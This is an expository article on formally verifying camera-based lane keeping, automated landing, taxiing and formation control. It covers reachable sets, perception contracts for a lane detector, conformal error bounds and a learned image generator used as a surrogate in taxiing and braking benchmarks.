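# Formal verification of vision-based lane keeping, automated landing and formation control

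## What has to be proved, and why a camera makes it hard

Formal verification means proving, usually with the help of software, that a system meets a stated requirement in every case its model allows. Control engineers have had such methods for decades for vehicles whose sensors deliver a handful of numbers, but cameras are a newer problem. Cars can use cameras to keep a lane, aircraft to taxi and land, and drones to hold a formation by comparing pictures of the ground. In each case the vehicle acts on what a vision component, usually a deep neural network, extracts from an image. Cameras are appealing partly because of their cost and partly because they work where other aids are missing. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) point to airports without an instrument landing system in *Refining Perception Contracts*, and Hsieh, Koh and colleagues (2022) point to places without GPS in *Assuring Safety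 of Vision-Based Swarm Formation Control*.

It is usually clear what a vehicle should do, such as stay in its lane, but it is hard to specify what the network must do with a particular image to achieve that. Research on this question is so new that Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025) believed their survey, *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, was the first.

### The closed loop

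Mitra and colleagues divide such a vehicle into four parts. A sensor produces an image, a perception network turns the image into an estimate of where the vehicle is, a controller turns the estimate into a command, and the vehicle's dynamics turn the command into a new position, from which the sensor takes the next image. In notation close to that of Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, one trip round this closed loop is

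z = p(x, e)

y = g(x) + v

u = h(y)

x′ = f(x, u)

Here x is the state, meaning the physical quantities that matter for safety, and e is the environment (light, weather, road surface). The image is z, the estimate is y, the command is u, and x′ is the state one time step later. The function g picks out the part of the state that the network should estimate. For a car in a lane, x holds position and heading, g(x) is the distance from the lane centre and the angle to it, and u is the steering angle.

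The second line defines the perception error v as the network's output minus the true value, so it assumes nothing about noise. This definition puts all the difficulties of the camera and the network into one term. The dynamics f and the controller h are usually formulas or code that an analyst can read, so if someone can bound v, the rest is a familiar kind of control problem. However, v depends on the state and the environment, so it would be a mistake to think of it as random noise. For example, a shadow across the road can push the estimate in the same direction on every frame while the car drives past.

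*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) treats end-to-end controllers, in which one network maps the image straight to the command. These controllers produce no intermediate estimate to compare with the true value, so there is no v to bound, and the analyst has to model the images themselves.

### Safety as a set of states

In all three tasks, the requirement defines a set of unsafe states. The proof must show that the closed loop, started from any allowed state in any allowed environment, never enters that set.

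For lane keeping, Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, call a state unsafe when the midpoint of the car's front axle is more than half the lane width from the centreline, which is 2 m in their case study. A car with a wheel over the edge of the lane can therefore still count as safe. The usual benchmark for taxiing also limits distance from the centreline. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) state that the aircraft must stay within 10 m of the runway centreline for 16 seconds.

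In landing, the set the aircraft must stay within changes along the approach. Li and colleagues follow an aircraft from 2,300 m out, down a slope of 3°, and require it to stay inside a sequence of rectangles that shrink towards the runway; an aircraft that leaves them has to go around. For touchdown, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets limits that apply to automatic landing with any sensor. Under *CS AWO.A.ALS.106 Performance demonstration*, the wheels should touch down between 60 m and 823 m past the runway threshold, with the outboard landing gear no more than 21 m from the centreline. The rule requires only that a landing outside these limits be improbable, both when all the variables follow their expected distributions and when one of them is at its most critical value.

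In a formation, the requirement concerns distances between vehicles. Hsieh, Koh and colleagues number their drones and require each to stay between a minimum and a maximum distance from the one before it. This formula covers only consecutive drones, so it does not rule out a collision between the first and the third. *Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader-Follower Multi-Robot Systems* (Suganda and Hu, 2026) adds a limit on the bearing, because a ground robot that follows a leader by camera must keep the leader in view. A robot that breaks this limit may not hit anything, but it can no longer locate its leader.

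All of these depend on what "every allowed environment" includes. A system's operational design domain, or ODD, is the stated set of light, weather and location conditions in which it is meant to work safely. An analyst can fix the ODD first and try to prove safety within it, or start with a broad range of conditions and narrow it until a proof succeeds, so that the ODD is a result of the analysis. Either way, someone has to be able to tell during operation whether the vehicle is still inside the ODD. Mitra and colleagues stress this point, and note that a vehicle in operation cannot measure every variable an analyst might want to use to define the ODD.

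### Where ordinary verification stalls

A sorting routine can be verified against a definition of a sorted list, but nobody can define a lane in terms of pixel values. Whether an image shows a car 0.4 m left of centre depends on where the car was when the camera took it, and that fact is not a formula over the pixels. So there is no specification to check the network against, even though the network is a well-defined mathematical function. Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues consider such a specification hard if not impossible to write, and work from the safety of the whole vehicle instead.

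Size is the next obstacle. The lane detector in their study takes colour images of 512 by 256 pixels, or 393,216 input numbers, while the car's state has only three variables. Dividing each state variable into 100 intervals gives a million cells, which a computer can check, but dividing each input number into just two gives a number of cells more than 118,000 digits long. Existing tools can handle neural controllers that receive a position and a speed. With images, according to *Action-Guided Reachability*, the sets these tools compute become loose and take a lot of computation to tighten. The networks are also large, with up to billions of parameters according to the survey.

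Nearly all of those possible inputs are meaningless static that no camera will ever produce. Restricting the proof to images that p yields for some real position and lighting would make it much easier, but this requires a description of p. No closed form exists, because p depends on the scene, the weather, the lens and the electronics. Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022), in *NNLander-VeriF*, name this missing link between state and image as a central challenge for vision-based landing. Researchers have worked around it by writing out the geometry of a simplified camera, by training a surrogate network to generate the images, or by leaving images out and bounding v as a function of the true state (a perception contract). None of these approaches fully removes the difficulty. For surrogates, Akinwande and colleagues note that the guarantee holds for the real system to the extent that the model is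 faithful.

Repeated simulation can find faults in full-scale code, but it cannot prove that there are none. A directed search for a failing case, known as falsification, finds faults faster. But the starting positions and lighting conditions form a continuum, and any number of runs tests only a few points of it. After finishing a landing proof, Li and colleagues also flew 30 simulated approaches from random starts in the conditions the proof covered, and all 30 met the requirement. Taken alone, those runs show only, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 9.5%. Lowering that bound to one in a million would take about three million runs without a failure, and the result would apply only to the mix of starts and weather from which the runs were drawn.

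### Reachable sets

A proof has to cover every possible run. The standard method is to compute a reachable set, which contains every state the system can enter within a given time. If this set contains no unsafe states, no run can reach one in that time.

Take a car reduced to a single number, its distance x from the lane centre in metres. At each step the controller removes half of the distance it believes it sees:

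x′ = x − 0.5(x + v) = 0.5x − 0.5v

Suppose the perception error v never exceeds 0.3 m in either direction, and the car starts no more than 0.5 m off centre. After one step its distance from the centre is at most 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.40 m. The bound then falls to 0.35 m, 0.325 m and so on, approaching 0.3 m without reaching it. The car may never settle, since the error can change at every frame, but it stays within these bounds. Any band around the centre at least 0.3 m wide on each side maps into itself, so a car inside it stays inside for ever, and there is no need to check each step separately. The band and the calculation that confirms it are together a certificate, something another person can check under the stated assumptions.

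In the toy example, proving that the car stays in its lane reduces to proving a bound on the network's error. With a lane boundary at 2 m, the same argument works for any error bound up to 2 m. The tolerable error is harder to calculate for a real car, which has a heading and limited steering, but the same reduction applies. The bound is on a physical quantity, measured in centimetres, and stating it doesn't require defining a lane in pixels.

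Nobody can compute the exact reachable set for realistic dynamics, so software computes a larger set that contains it, in a convenient shape such as a box, an ellipsoid or a polynomial with an error interval. This is called over-approximation. If the larger set avoids every unsafe state, so does the true set, but the larger set may include unsafe states that the vehicle would never reach. For example, a crude tool applied to the toy car might bound x and 0.5(x + v) separately and then subtract, ignoring the fact that both contain the same x. It would report bounds of 0.9 m, 1.5 m and 2.4 m for the first three steps, and the third bound extends outside the lane even though the car itself is safe. The error grows because each step starts from the previous step's overestimate. Much of the work in practical verification goes into reducing this error, by cutting the starting set into small cells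 or by treating several steps together, and a cell can still end up neither proved safe nor shown unsafe.

### Bounding the error

The 0.3 m in the example was chosen arbitrarily, and many methods take such a number as given. The technique in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025), for instance, verifies controllers under a bounded perception error. Discussing related work, Geng and colleagues argue that a bound chosen by hand gives no formal guarantee for the actual system. Two tools help to improve on such a bound, and they serve different purposes.

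Robustness verification analyses the network alone. Given an image z₀, it proves that the output stays within a set distance of the output for z₀ whenever each pixel changes by at most some small ε. One family of algorithms pushes linear upper and lower bounds through the network layer by layer. Another encodes the network exactly, with a binary variable for each unit that might switch on or off. When the bounds are too loose to decide, a verifier splits the problem and repeats the analysis on each part. The resulting proof covers infinitely many images, but all of them are close to z₀ pixel by pixel. Moving the car sideways by 10 cm shifts every lane marking in the picture and can change many pixels by far more than ε. The proof also doesn't establish that the output for z₀ was correct, so a network can be verified as robust even if its position estimate is wrong by a metre.

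Conformal prediction computes an error bound from measured errors. Suppose someone drives with an accurate reference sensor and records 99 perception errors. The bound at the 95% level is the 95th smallest of these, since ⌈(99 + 1) × 0.95⌉ = 95. If it is 0.3 m, a new error will be at most 0.3 m with probability at least 95%. This is because the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the old ones, and 95 of those places put it at or below 0.3 m. The argument uses no formula for the distribution of errors and no knowledge of the network.

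Conformal prediction assumes exchangeability, meaning that the order of the data carries no information, so the new case is statistically like the calibration cases. Successive frames of one drive violate this assumption, because a network that is 0.2 m off now will probably be about 0.2 m off a thirtieth of a second later. A change in conditions can violate it too, since errors gathered on dry roads need not resemble errors in rain. A common way to handle the dependence between frames is to compute a separate bound for each time step and divide the permitted failure probability among the steps. Geng and colleagues describe this method as too conservative over long horizons. For a drive of 320 steps at 95% overall, each step may fail with a probability of only about 0.016%, and the rank formula gives no finite bound with fewer than 6,399 calibration drives. The alternative is to treat a whole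 drive as one data point, as Suganda and Hu do. They state that the calibration runs and the new run must then share the same controller, perception software, class of environment and distribution of starting states. The controller matters because it determines which positions the robot visits, and hence which images its camera takes.

### What a guarantee can mean

Papers in this field use "guarantee" for statements of quite different strength. The toy car's proof covers all cases in a model and involves no probabilities. If every error is at most 0.3 m, no sequence of errors takes the car beyond its starting band.

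One can instead put a distribution on the error and compute the probability that the car ever leaves its lane. That probability is exact for the model but very sensitive to what the model leaves out. If the network has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding its error bound in each frame, independently of the others, the chance of at least one bad frame in 320 is about 27%. If bad frames cluster, that chance is lower, but a car that meets one is likely to meet several in a row, which may be worse for steering.

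Conformal prediction gives statistical confidence from samples. Its 95% applies to the whole procedure of drawing calibration data, computing a bound and applying it to a new case, not to the particular stretch of road ahead. A proof can also combine different kinds of guarantee, and its conclusion is then only as strong as the weakest of them. If the 0.3 m bound holds over an entire drive with 95% probability, the reachable set built on it contains the car with at least 95% probability, and rigorous arithmetic in between does not strengthen that guarantee.

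Mitra and colleagues sort the literature by how each method represents perception. Some methods replace the camera and network with a table of error frequencies and compute a probability of failure. Others use perception contracts, or work backwards from the safety requirement to the weakest condition on the network that would guarantee it. A third group keeps the network and uses a geometric or learned model to supply its images. The last group uses simulation, along with formal descriptions of the scenarios, statistical estimates of the failure rate, and monitors that run on the vehicle. The survey's table lists contracts as giving non-probabilistic guarantees. That is accurate for the step from contract to safe motion, but the same researchers use sampling to establish whether the network satisfies the contract.

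## Lane keeping on the road: bounding the lane detector's error with a contract

Hsieh and colleagues at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign developed a way to bound a lane detector's error as a function of the car's true position, which they described in a 2021 preprint. *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, by Hsieh, Li and colleagues, is a fuller version presented at the embedded software conference EMSOFT in 2022. They prove that the car is safe if the detector's errors stay within certain limits, and then measure how often the errors stay within those limits.

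### The car and its lane detector

The car is a Polaris GEM e2, a small electric vehicle, in the robot simulator Gazebo. It drives at a constant 2.8 m/s (about 10 km/h) along a straight lane 4 m wide. Its state consists of the distance ℓ along the road, the sideways position w of the front axle's midpoint (positive to the left of the centreline) and the heading θ. One time step of Δt = 0.1 s changes the state as follows:

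ℓ′ = ℓ + s Δt cos(θ + δ)

w′ = w + s Δt sin(θ + δ)

θ′ = θ + (s Δt / L) sin δ

Here δ is the steering angle, s is the speed and L = 1.75 m is the distance between the axles. Engineers call this the kinematic bicycle model, because it merges each pair of wheels into one.

The steering law, known as the Stanley controller, needs two numbers from the camera: the offset d from the car to the lane centre, and the difference ψ between the lane's direction and the car's. On this road the true values are d = −w and ψ = −θ. The controller sets

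δ = ψ + arctan(0.45 d / s)

and limits the result to 0.61 radians (35°) either way. The first term turns the wheels parallel to the lane and the second points them towards its centre. A car 1 m left of centre and parallel to the lane steers about 9° to the right, which brings its front axle 4.4 cm closer to the centreline in one step.

The estimates of d and ψ come from LaneNet, an open-source lane detector with two 18-layer subnetworks that find lane-marking pixels and sort them into separate lines. Other code then fits a curve to each line, projects the curves onto a view from above and computes the offset and heading. Errors can enter at any of these stages, so the method treats the whole chain from scene to estimate as a black box.

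### Replacing the camera with a set of estimates

Suppose that for each true state x, the real estimate always lies in a set M(x), whatever the light or road surface. One can then replace the camera and network in the model with an adversary that chooses any estimate from M(x) at every step. If the car is safe against this adversary, it is safe with the real camera. A larger M(x) is more likely to contain the real estimates but makes safety harder to prove. Hsieh and colleagues take the centre of the set from data and its size from the safety proof.

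The proof needs an invariant, a condition that every step preserves. It requires that the tracking error E = √(d² + ψ²), with d in metres and ψ in radians, never increase. (Control engineers call such a quantity a Lyapunov function.) The car starts within 1.2 m of the centreline and within 15° of the lane's direction, so E is at most 1.23 at the start. As long as the heading stays in the range analysed, the offset d therefore never exceeds 1.23 m, well short of the lane boundary at 2 m.

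The researchers next divide this range of offsets and headings into a grid of 40, 80 or 160 cells. In each cell they run LaneNet on simulated images and fit a linear function that predicts its average estimate from the true values. This prediction is the centre of a disc, M(x). The centre often lies some way from the true values because LaneNet is biased, and the bias differs from cell to cell. Gurobi, an optimisation solver, then searches all states in the cell for the estimate closest to the centre that would make E increase. The disc's radius is the distance to that estimate, less a small allowance for solver error, so no estimate inside the disc makes E increase.

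The car is therefore safe by construction when M takes the place of its camera. As a further check, the researchers wrote M as conditions in C and ran CBMC, a program checker, on it together with the code for the controller and the vehicle model. This can catch differences between a formula and its implementation. For example, the code uses a different function to compute the arctangent so that it avoids dividing by zero.

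LaneNet's data determine only the centre of each disc. The radius depends on what the controller can tolerate, and it would be the same even if LaneNet's estimates were scattered ten times as widely. Whether the real estimates fall inside the discs is a separate question. *Counterexample Guided Synthesis of Perception Models and Control*, from the same period, also infers simple perception models from data. One of its two case studies is lane keeping with classical computer vision.

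### How often LaneNet stays inside the discs

To measure how often the estimates fall inside the disc, Hsieh and colleagues drew test images uniformly from each cell, on straight roads with two, four and six lanes, by day and at dawn. They call this share precision. In the finest grid, several cells exceed 90%. Precision rises as the cells get smaller, because a linear fit is more accurate over a small cell and the radius is no longer set by a distant worst case. It also rises when the test images show only the two-lane road.

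Each cell has at least 300 test images. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, the true precision is at most 0.062 below the measured value with 90% confidence. Even a cell where all 300 estimates fall inside the disc is only guaranteed a precision of 93.8%. The 90% confidence applies to each cell separately, so for the bound to hold for all 160 cells at once with the same confidence, the margin has to grow to about 0.11.

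Precision is lowest around the lane centre because of the steering law. With perfect estimates, the front axle of a car 1 m left of centre moves towards the centreline at an angle of 9.1°, whatever the car's heading (unless the steering reaches its limit). The heading estimate can therefore be wrong by up to 9.1° before the axle starts to move outwards. This tolerance falls to 0.9° at 10 cm from the centre and to zero at the centre. No real detector is that accurate, so a proof that requires the tracking error never to increase has to fail there.

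Hsieh and colleagues argue that the low-precision cells in the middle of the grid matter little, since a car in these states is centred and aligned. That is true of the car's position at that moment, but the proof still has a gap where a well-behaved car spends most of its time. Their second version of the invariant is a better answer. It requires only that E stay below 1.27, which removes the low-precision cells in the middle. Others remain in two corners of the grid, where the car is far from the centre and pointing outwards, and the researchers regard these states as truly unsafe.

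They also ran the coarsest version of M in the simulator, choosing a random estimate from the disc at each step. Over 50 runs, the average tracking error was close to that of the car with LaneNet. Each run lasted 3 seconds and covered about 8 m of road.

The same method gave similar results on a farm robot that drives between two rows of crops 0.76 m apart. The robot uses a ResNet-18 instead of LaneNet for perception and steers by turning its wheels at different speeds. It must stay within 0.38 m of the middle to avoid hitting the plants. It must also stay within 30° of the row's direction, because beyond that the network becomes so inaccurate that the robot may never recover. The test images came from simulated fields of maize at three stages of growth and tobacco at two. As before, precision was low around the equilibrium and in two corners, and improved with finer grids.

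### Why the bound should depend on the state

Detectors often make larger errors when the car is badly placed, and a single worst-case number wastes that information. Take again the car whose state is just its offset x, with x′ = x − 0.5(x + v), and suppose that for offsets up to 1 m the perception error satisfies

|v| ≤ 0.1 + 0.5|x|

Substituting this bound gives

|x′| ≤ 0.5|x| + 0.5(0.1 + 0.5|x|) = 0.75|x| + 0.05

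From 1 m, the bound on the offset falls to 0.80 m, 0.65 m and 0.54 m, and approaches 0.2 m. Using only the largest error in this range, 0.6 m, gives |x′| ≤ 0.5|x| + 0.3 instead. That bound falls to 0.80 m, 0.70 m and 0.65 m, and never goes below 0.6 m. The network and its errors are the same in both calculations, but the state-dependent bound gives a limit on the offset that is one third as large.

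For a bound of the form a + b|x|, the limit is a/(1 − b), so the error can grow with the offset as long as b is less than 1. At b = 1 the error can be as large as the offset, and the controller may never reduce the offset.

*State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) reports the same advantage for statistical error bounds. Bounds that vary with the state gave tighter safety guarantees than earlier methods on the mountain car, a standard control benchmark.

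### Perception contracts

*Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) replaced the discs with logical formulas and defined perception contracts in general. A perception contract is a condition C on the true value g(x) and the estimate y. It must guarantee that if the system satisfies the invariant and C(g(x), y) holds, the system still satisfies the invariant after the controller acts on y.

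The contract splits the safety argument into two parts. Correctness means the closed loop is safe with any estimates the contract allows. Conformance means the real camera and network produce only such estimates in every state the vehicle can reach. Astorga and colleagues prove that the real vehicle is safe if both hold and the vehicle model covers everything the real vehicle can do.

They find a contract by alternating between a learning program and a checker, Gurobi. The learner receives pairs of true and estimated values, labeled by whether each pair preserves the invariant, and builds a decision tree that separates the two kinds without error. The tree's tests are simple inequalities on sums and differences of the variables. Gurobi then searches for a pair that the tree accepts but that would break the invariant. If it finds one, the learner adds it to the data as a forbidden pair and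 builds a new tree. The loop ends when Gurobi finds no such pair, and the last tree is the contract.

One of the resulting contracts covers the cell in which the car is 0.6 to 1.2 m left of centre and points roughly 6° to 9° towards the centreline. Let a be the offset error in metres and b the heading error in radians, both positive when they make the car steer too far left. If a + b is below 0.163, the contract requires only that b be less than 0.132 (7.6°). If a + b is between 0.163 and 0.415, it adds a condition that mostly holds in the outer part of the cell. Above 0.415, no estimate satisfies the contract. The contract sets no lower limit on either error, a one-sided rule that a disc around the average estimate cannot express. Negative errors turn the car harder towards the centre, which does no harm over a single step because the steering angle has a limit.

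The training data were 24,144 LaneNet estimates from the same kinds of road and light as before, divided among a grid of 40 cells. Under the strict invariant, which requires that E never increase, all of LaneNet's estimates were harmless in only 22 cells. Astorga and colleagues therefore relaxed the invariant to let E rise as long as it stays below 1.0, which raised the number to 30. Their program then found contracts in all 40 cells for speeds anywhere between 2.5 and 3.0 m/s. The relaxed invariant still implies that the car stays in its lane, but no longer that it returns to the centre.

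In the other 10 cells, some of LaneNet's estimates broke even the relaxed invariant. A contract there covers only the estimates that preserve the invariant, so LaneNet already violates it on the training images. Some of these cells are near the edge of the lane with the car pointing outwards, and the researchers report that the detector often fails there and the controller drives off the road. All 40 cells lie in the range of allowed starting positions, so the failures in these 10 mean that the theorem does not certify this car over its whole starting range.

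The table compares the contracts with the earlier discs at a fixed speed and with the relaxed invariant. "Safe cells" are those where all the training estimates were harmless. The two-variable contracts use only the offset and heading errors, while the four-variable contracts use the true and estimated values separately.

| | Discs | Contracts, two variables | Contracts, four variables |
|---|---|---|---|
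| Cells solved | 40 of 40 | 38 of 40 | 33 of 40 |
| Average time per cell | 5.3 s | 93.7 s | 97.6 s |
| Harmless training estimates covered, average over safe cells | 94.7% | 100% | 99.98% |
| The same, worst safe cell | 64.2% | 100% | 99.6% |
| The same, average over other cells | 50.9% | 100% | 100% |

Astorga and colleagues also tested the contracts on 800 simulated drives of 20 seconds each. They report a precision of 99.9% in the safe cells and between 80% and 89% in the others, with the relaxed invariant. Precision here is the share of estimates on which the contract agrees with a direct check of the invariant. This includes bad estimates that the contract correctly rejects, so precision doesn't measure how often LaneNet conforms to the contract.

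The correctness part also has a small gap. Rounding and approximated trigonometric functions sometimes cause Gurobi to return counterexamples that the contract already excludes. When Gurobi returned only these false counterexamples, the researchers accepted the contract, though they acknowledge that this does not strictly prove it safe.

A contract can also reveal faults that don't show up in a safe drive. In one simulated scene, the car is in the right-hand lane of a three-lane road, but LaneNet detects only two lanes and places the car in the left one. As a result, the car keeps its heading when it should steer right. This estimate preserves the invariant at low speed but not at higher speeds, so it violates the contract, which must hold for the whole range of speeds.

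This check needs the true position, which is available on a test track with extra sensors but not on an ordinary road. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses contracts in reverse, to infer from an estimate which true states could have produced it. The controller then acts on the riskiest of these states. Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) extended contracts to automated landing.

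### What a precision of 95% leaves open

Unlike correctness, conformance to M is measured rather than proved. At 2.8 m/s and ten estimates a second, the car makes about 3,570 estimates per kilometre. If 95% of the estimates fall inside M at every point of the drive, roughly 180 per kilometre fall outside. At 99.9%, three or four do. If misses are independent, a 99% chance of driving a kilometre without one would require a miss rate below about three in a million. Demonstrating that rate would take about a million random images without a miss.

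A miss means only that the proof does not cover that step, not that the car crashes. In the bicycle model, a car that is parallel to the lane moves at most 16 cm sideways in one step, even at full steering lock. Starting 1.2 m from the centre, it would cross the lane boundary only after five consecutive steps of full lock in the wrong direction, and starting from the centre, only after nine. Hsieh and colleagues suggest more generally that a moving vehicle can be robust to occasional misclassifications because natural signals change smoothly.

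This reply works for isolated misses but is weaker for the runs of misses that similar consecutive frames tend to produce. The missing lane in the three-lane scene could cause such a run. Precision measured on independently drawn images doesn't measure how misses cluster, so the same value could reflect 180 brief, harmless misses per kilometre or a few long failures.

The researchers warn that precision can't be read as the probability that the system is safe without knowing how the test distribution relates to the states and environments the car will meet. They recommend using the precision maps to find where perception is fragile and to define the operational design domain (ODD). In *Abstractions for Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems*, Hsieh (2023) argues for combining proof and testing in this way. He cites an estimate that validating a fatality rate as low as that of human drivers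 would take about 8.8 billion miles of driving. Testing the detector against a contract requires far less driving, because every image with a known position is a test, whether or not anything goes wrong.

That advantage depends on having the right images. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) argues that this work does not account for the shift between the model and real data. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) proposes verifying a system and then validating the result in the environment where the system will operate.

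### Straight roads and bends

These proofs also assume a straight road and an environment that stays the same for the whole drive, so the car never passes from sunlight into shade. On a bend with a radius of 50 m, the lane's direction changes by about 0.3° per step at this speed. A perfectly centred and aligned car with perfect perception would steer straight ahead, and its tracking error would rise at once. The strict invariant therefore fails on a bend even without any perception error, and a proof for curved roads would need a new invariant or a steering law that accounts for the curvature.

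*Robust Offset-Free Lane-Keeping Control Framework for Vision-Only Automated Vehicles* (2026) takes up the second option. Its controller estimates the curvature as a disturbance and cancels it, so the car can follow tight curves without a lasting offset. The paper also measures the uncertainty of its vision system in experiments, but it does not derive a contract that a lane detector would have to meet.

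## Taxiing along the centreline: replacing the camera with a learned image generator

A perception contract lets an analyst avoid describing the camera's images. The alternative is to train a network to generate those images, so that a verifier can analyse the whole closed loop, pixels included. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) applies this approach to an aircraft taxiing down a runway. This set-up has become a common benchmark, and other researchers have used the same task to compute probabilities of failure.

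### The taxiing benchmark

The aircraft is a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan with a camera on its right wing. It rolls at a constant 5 m/s down runway 04 of Grant County International Airport in the flight simulator X-Plane 11. Its state consists of the cross-track position p, which is its distance to one side of the centreline, and the heading error θ, the angle between its nose and the runway. A time step of Δt = 0.05 s changes them as follows:

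p′ = p + v Δt sin θ

θ′ = θ + (v Δt / L) tan φ

Here v is the speed, φ is the steering angle and L = 5 m is the distance between the front and rear wheels.

Software crops each camera frame, turns it grey and shrinks it to 8 × 16 pixels in a way that keeps the runway markings bright. A small neural network reads these 128 numbers and produces estimates p̂ and θ̂, from which a proportional law sets the steering:

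φ = −0.74 p̂ − 0.44 θ̂

With p̂ in metres and the angles in degrees, an aircraft 5 m off the centreline and parallel to it steers 3.7° back towards the centre. The controller updates φ once a second and holds it constant between updates.

The runway's edges are 10 m from the centreline. Katz and colleagues wanted to prove that the aircraft never crosses them and that it ends up near the centre.

### A network that draws runways

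A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator learns to distinguish these images from real ones. In a conditional GAN (cGAN), both networks also receive a label. Here the label is the state (p, θ), so the generator learns to produce the image the camera would take in that state. Its random inputs, called latent variables, account for differences between images taken at the same p and θ. Katz and colleagues used two latent variables, mainly to represent the aircraft's position along the runway, which determines whether a dash of the centreline is in view.

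The researchers trained the cGAN on 10,000 X-Plane images from a 200 m stretch of the runway, with positions up to 11 m from the centreline and headings up to 30° off. It produced good images, but most verifiers could not handle its convolutional layers, so the researchers trained a simpler network, with four hidden layers of 256 units, to reproduce its output. They also tried training the simpler network directly against the discriminator, but it learned to produce only images of the gaps between the dashes. This failure, known as mode collapse, is a particular hazard in verification because a generator that produces fewer kinds of image makes the proof easier, and the verifier's output does not reveal the missing images.

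The generator's output has the same format as the perception network's input, so the two can be joined into one network. The combined network takes four numbers as input (p, θ and the two latents), while the perception network alone took 128. A verifier can treat the combined network like any controller with a few numerical inputs.

### From cell to cell

Katz and colleagues divided the state space into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells, each about 17 cm wide and 0.47° high. For every cell, a verifier computed the smallest and largest steering angles that the joined network can produce for any state in the cell and any values of the latents. They then put these extremes into the equations of motion to get a rectangle of possible next states. For example, the upper bound on the next heading combines the largest heading in the cell with the largest steering angle. Every cell the rectangle touches counts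 as reachable.

To find the safe starting states, the researchers marked all cells beyond the runway's edges as failures and worked backwards, marking every cell from which a marked cell is reachable. The unmarked cells are proved safe. They include every position on the runway, provided the heading error is reasonably small. The inconclusive cells on the runway are those where the aircraft is near an edge and pointing outwards, probably with no room to turn back.

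A forward calculation proves that the aircraft returns to a small region around the centre from any position on the runway and any heading within 10°. The reachable set shrinks for 16 seconds, then settles into this region and stays there. Some of these starts are at the edge of the runway and point outwards, so the aircraft must briefly cross the edge before it returns. Only the backward analysis shows which starts keep the aircraft on the runway throughout.

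The early results also showed strange artefacts in images generated from extreme latent values. The researchers therefore limited each latent to ±0.8 instead of ±1, which removes 36% of the square of possible latent values. By their measure, this hardly reduced how well the generator covered the training images. But a latent value of 0.8 doesn't correspond to any physical quantity, so we can't tell which runway conditions the final proof includes.

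### Composing and unrolling

This method produces larger rectangles than necessary, for two reasons. It combines the largest heading with the largest steering angle, as the crude tool did for the toy car, even though an aircraft that points further left also steers further right. It also rounds each rectangle up to whole cells, which adds more excess at every step. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) reduces both errors with two techniques, composition and unrolling. Composition adds the equations of motion to the joined network, so the verifier bounds the next state directly and keeps track of how steering depends on position. Unrolling chains several control periods into one larger network and rounds up to whole cells only at the end.

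Cai and colleagues' first attempt at composition failed because the verifier's bounds on the steering angle were so loose that they extended past 90°, where the tangent is infinite. They switched to a tool that tracks exactly how each output depends on the inputs, and combined it with a linear approximation of the motion plus a bound on its error. Starting from a single cell, the original method gave 55 reachable cells after two control periods, compared with 40 for composition and 25 for composition with two-step unrolling. From the full starting set, the region around the centre in which the aircraft eventually stays shrank from 661 cells with the original method to 383 with composition and 240 with two-step unrolling added.

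This extra accuracy can decide whether a proof succeeds. When the researchers doubled the width and height of the cells, only the two-step method could prove that the aircraft stays on the runway. However, two-step analysis took 3,955 hours of machine time, compared with 51 hours for one step.

### The emergency-braking benchmark

Cai and colleagues also introduced a harder task, in which a car approaches a stationary vehicle and must stop before hitting it. The state consists of the distance to the vehicle (0 to 60 m) and the car's speed (0 to 30 m/s). A grid of 100 × 100 cells covers these ranges. A network estimates the distance from a 32 × 32 pixel greyscale image, and the controller uses this estimate and the true speed to set the brakes 20 times a second. The cGAN generates images from the distance and four latent variables.

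One-step analysis could not prove any cell safe, even the one where the car is almost 60 m from the obstacle and nearly at rest. There the car moves at most 1.5 cm per control period, but cells are 60 cm wide. The analysis rounds up to whole cells, so at every step it moves the car's possible position one cell closer and restores the speed the car has just lost. The reachable set therefore eventually includes the obstacle. Unrolling three steps proved 2,669 cells safe. Simulations found collisions from 3,463 others, and 3,868 cells (38.7%) remained unresolved. Reducing the control rate to 10 Hz cut the unresolved share to 7.4%. The car brakes slightly worse at this rate, but it moves further in each period, so rounding matters less.

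Akinwande and colleagues closed the remaining gap in 2026, using the same grey-image cGAN at 20 Hz. Their procedure first simulates thousands of runs from each cell to look for a collision. If it finds none, it computes reachable sets step by step, splitting the cell into smaller pieces where the bounds are too loose, and then tries unrolling. Finally, it carries the reachable set forward to an intermediate time and computes backwards from the obstacle to show that no state in the set can still collide. The procedure verified 6,536 cells, falsified 3,464 and left none undecided. The backward analysis decided 3,774 of the verified cells, while unrolling decided only three, for reasons the researchers have not yet found.

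The computation took 1,043 GPU-hours, about 1,030 of them on cells that the earlier method had left unresolved. Akinwande and colleagues give 374 GPU-hours for the earlier method on this benchmark, though Cai and colleagues attribute that figure to the 10 Hz version in their appendix. As a minor caveat, the researchers do not claim that the new bounds are sound against rounding errors in the bounding software.

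The procedure could resolve every cell even if the controller crashed from all of them, so resolving every cell does not show that the controller is safe. A falsified cell contains at least one starting state from which the car hits the obstacle for some sequence of images the generator can produce. Other states in the cell may be safe, but the procedure marks the whole cell as unsafe so that the verified region contains only safe starting states.

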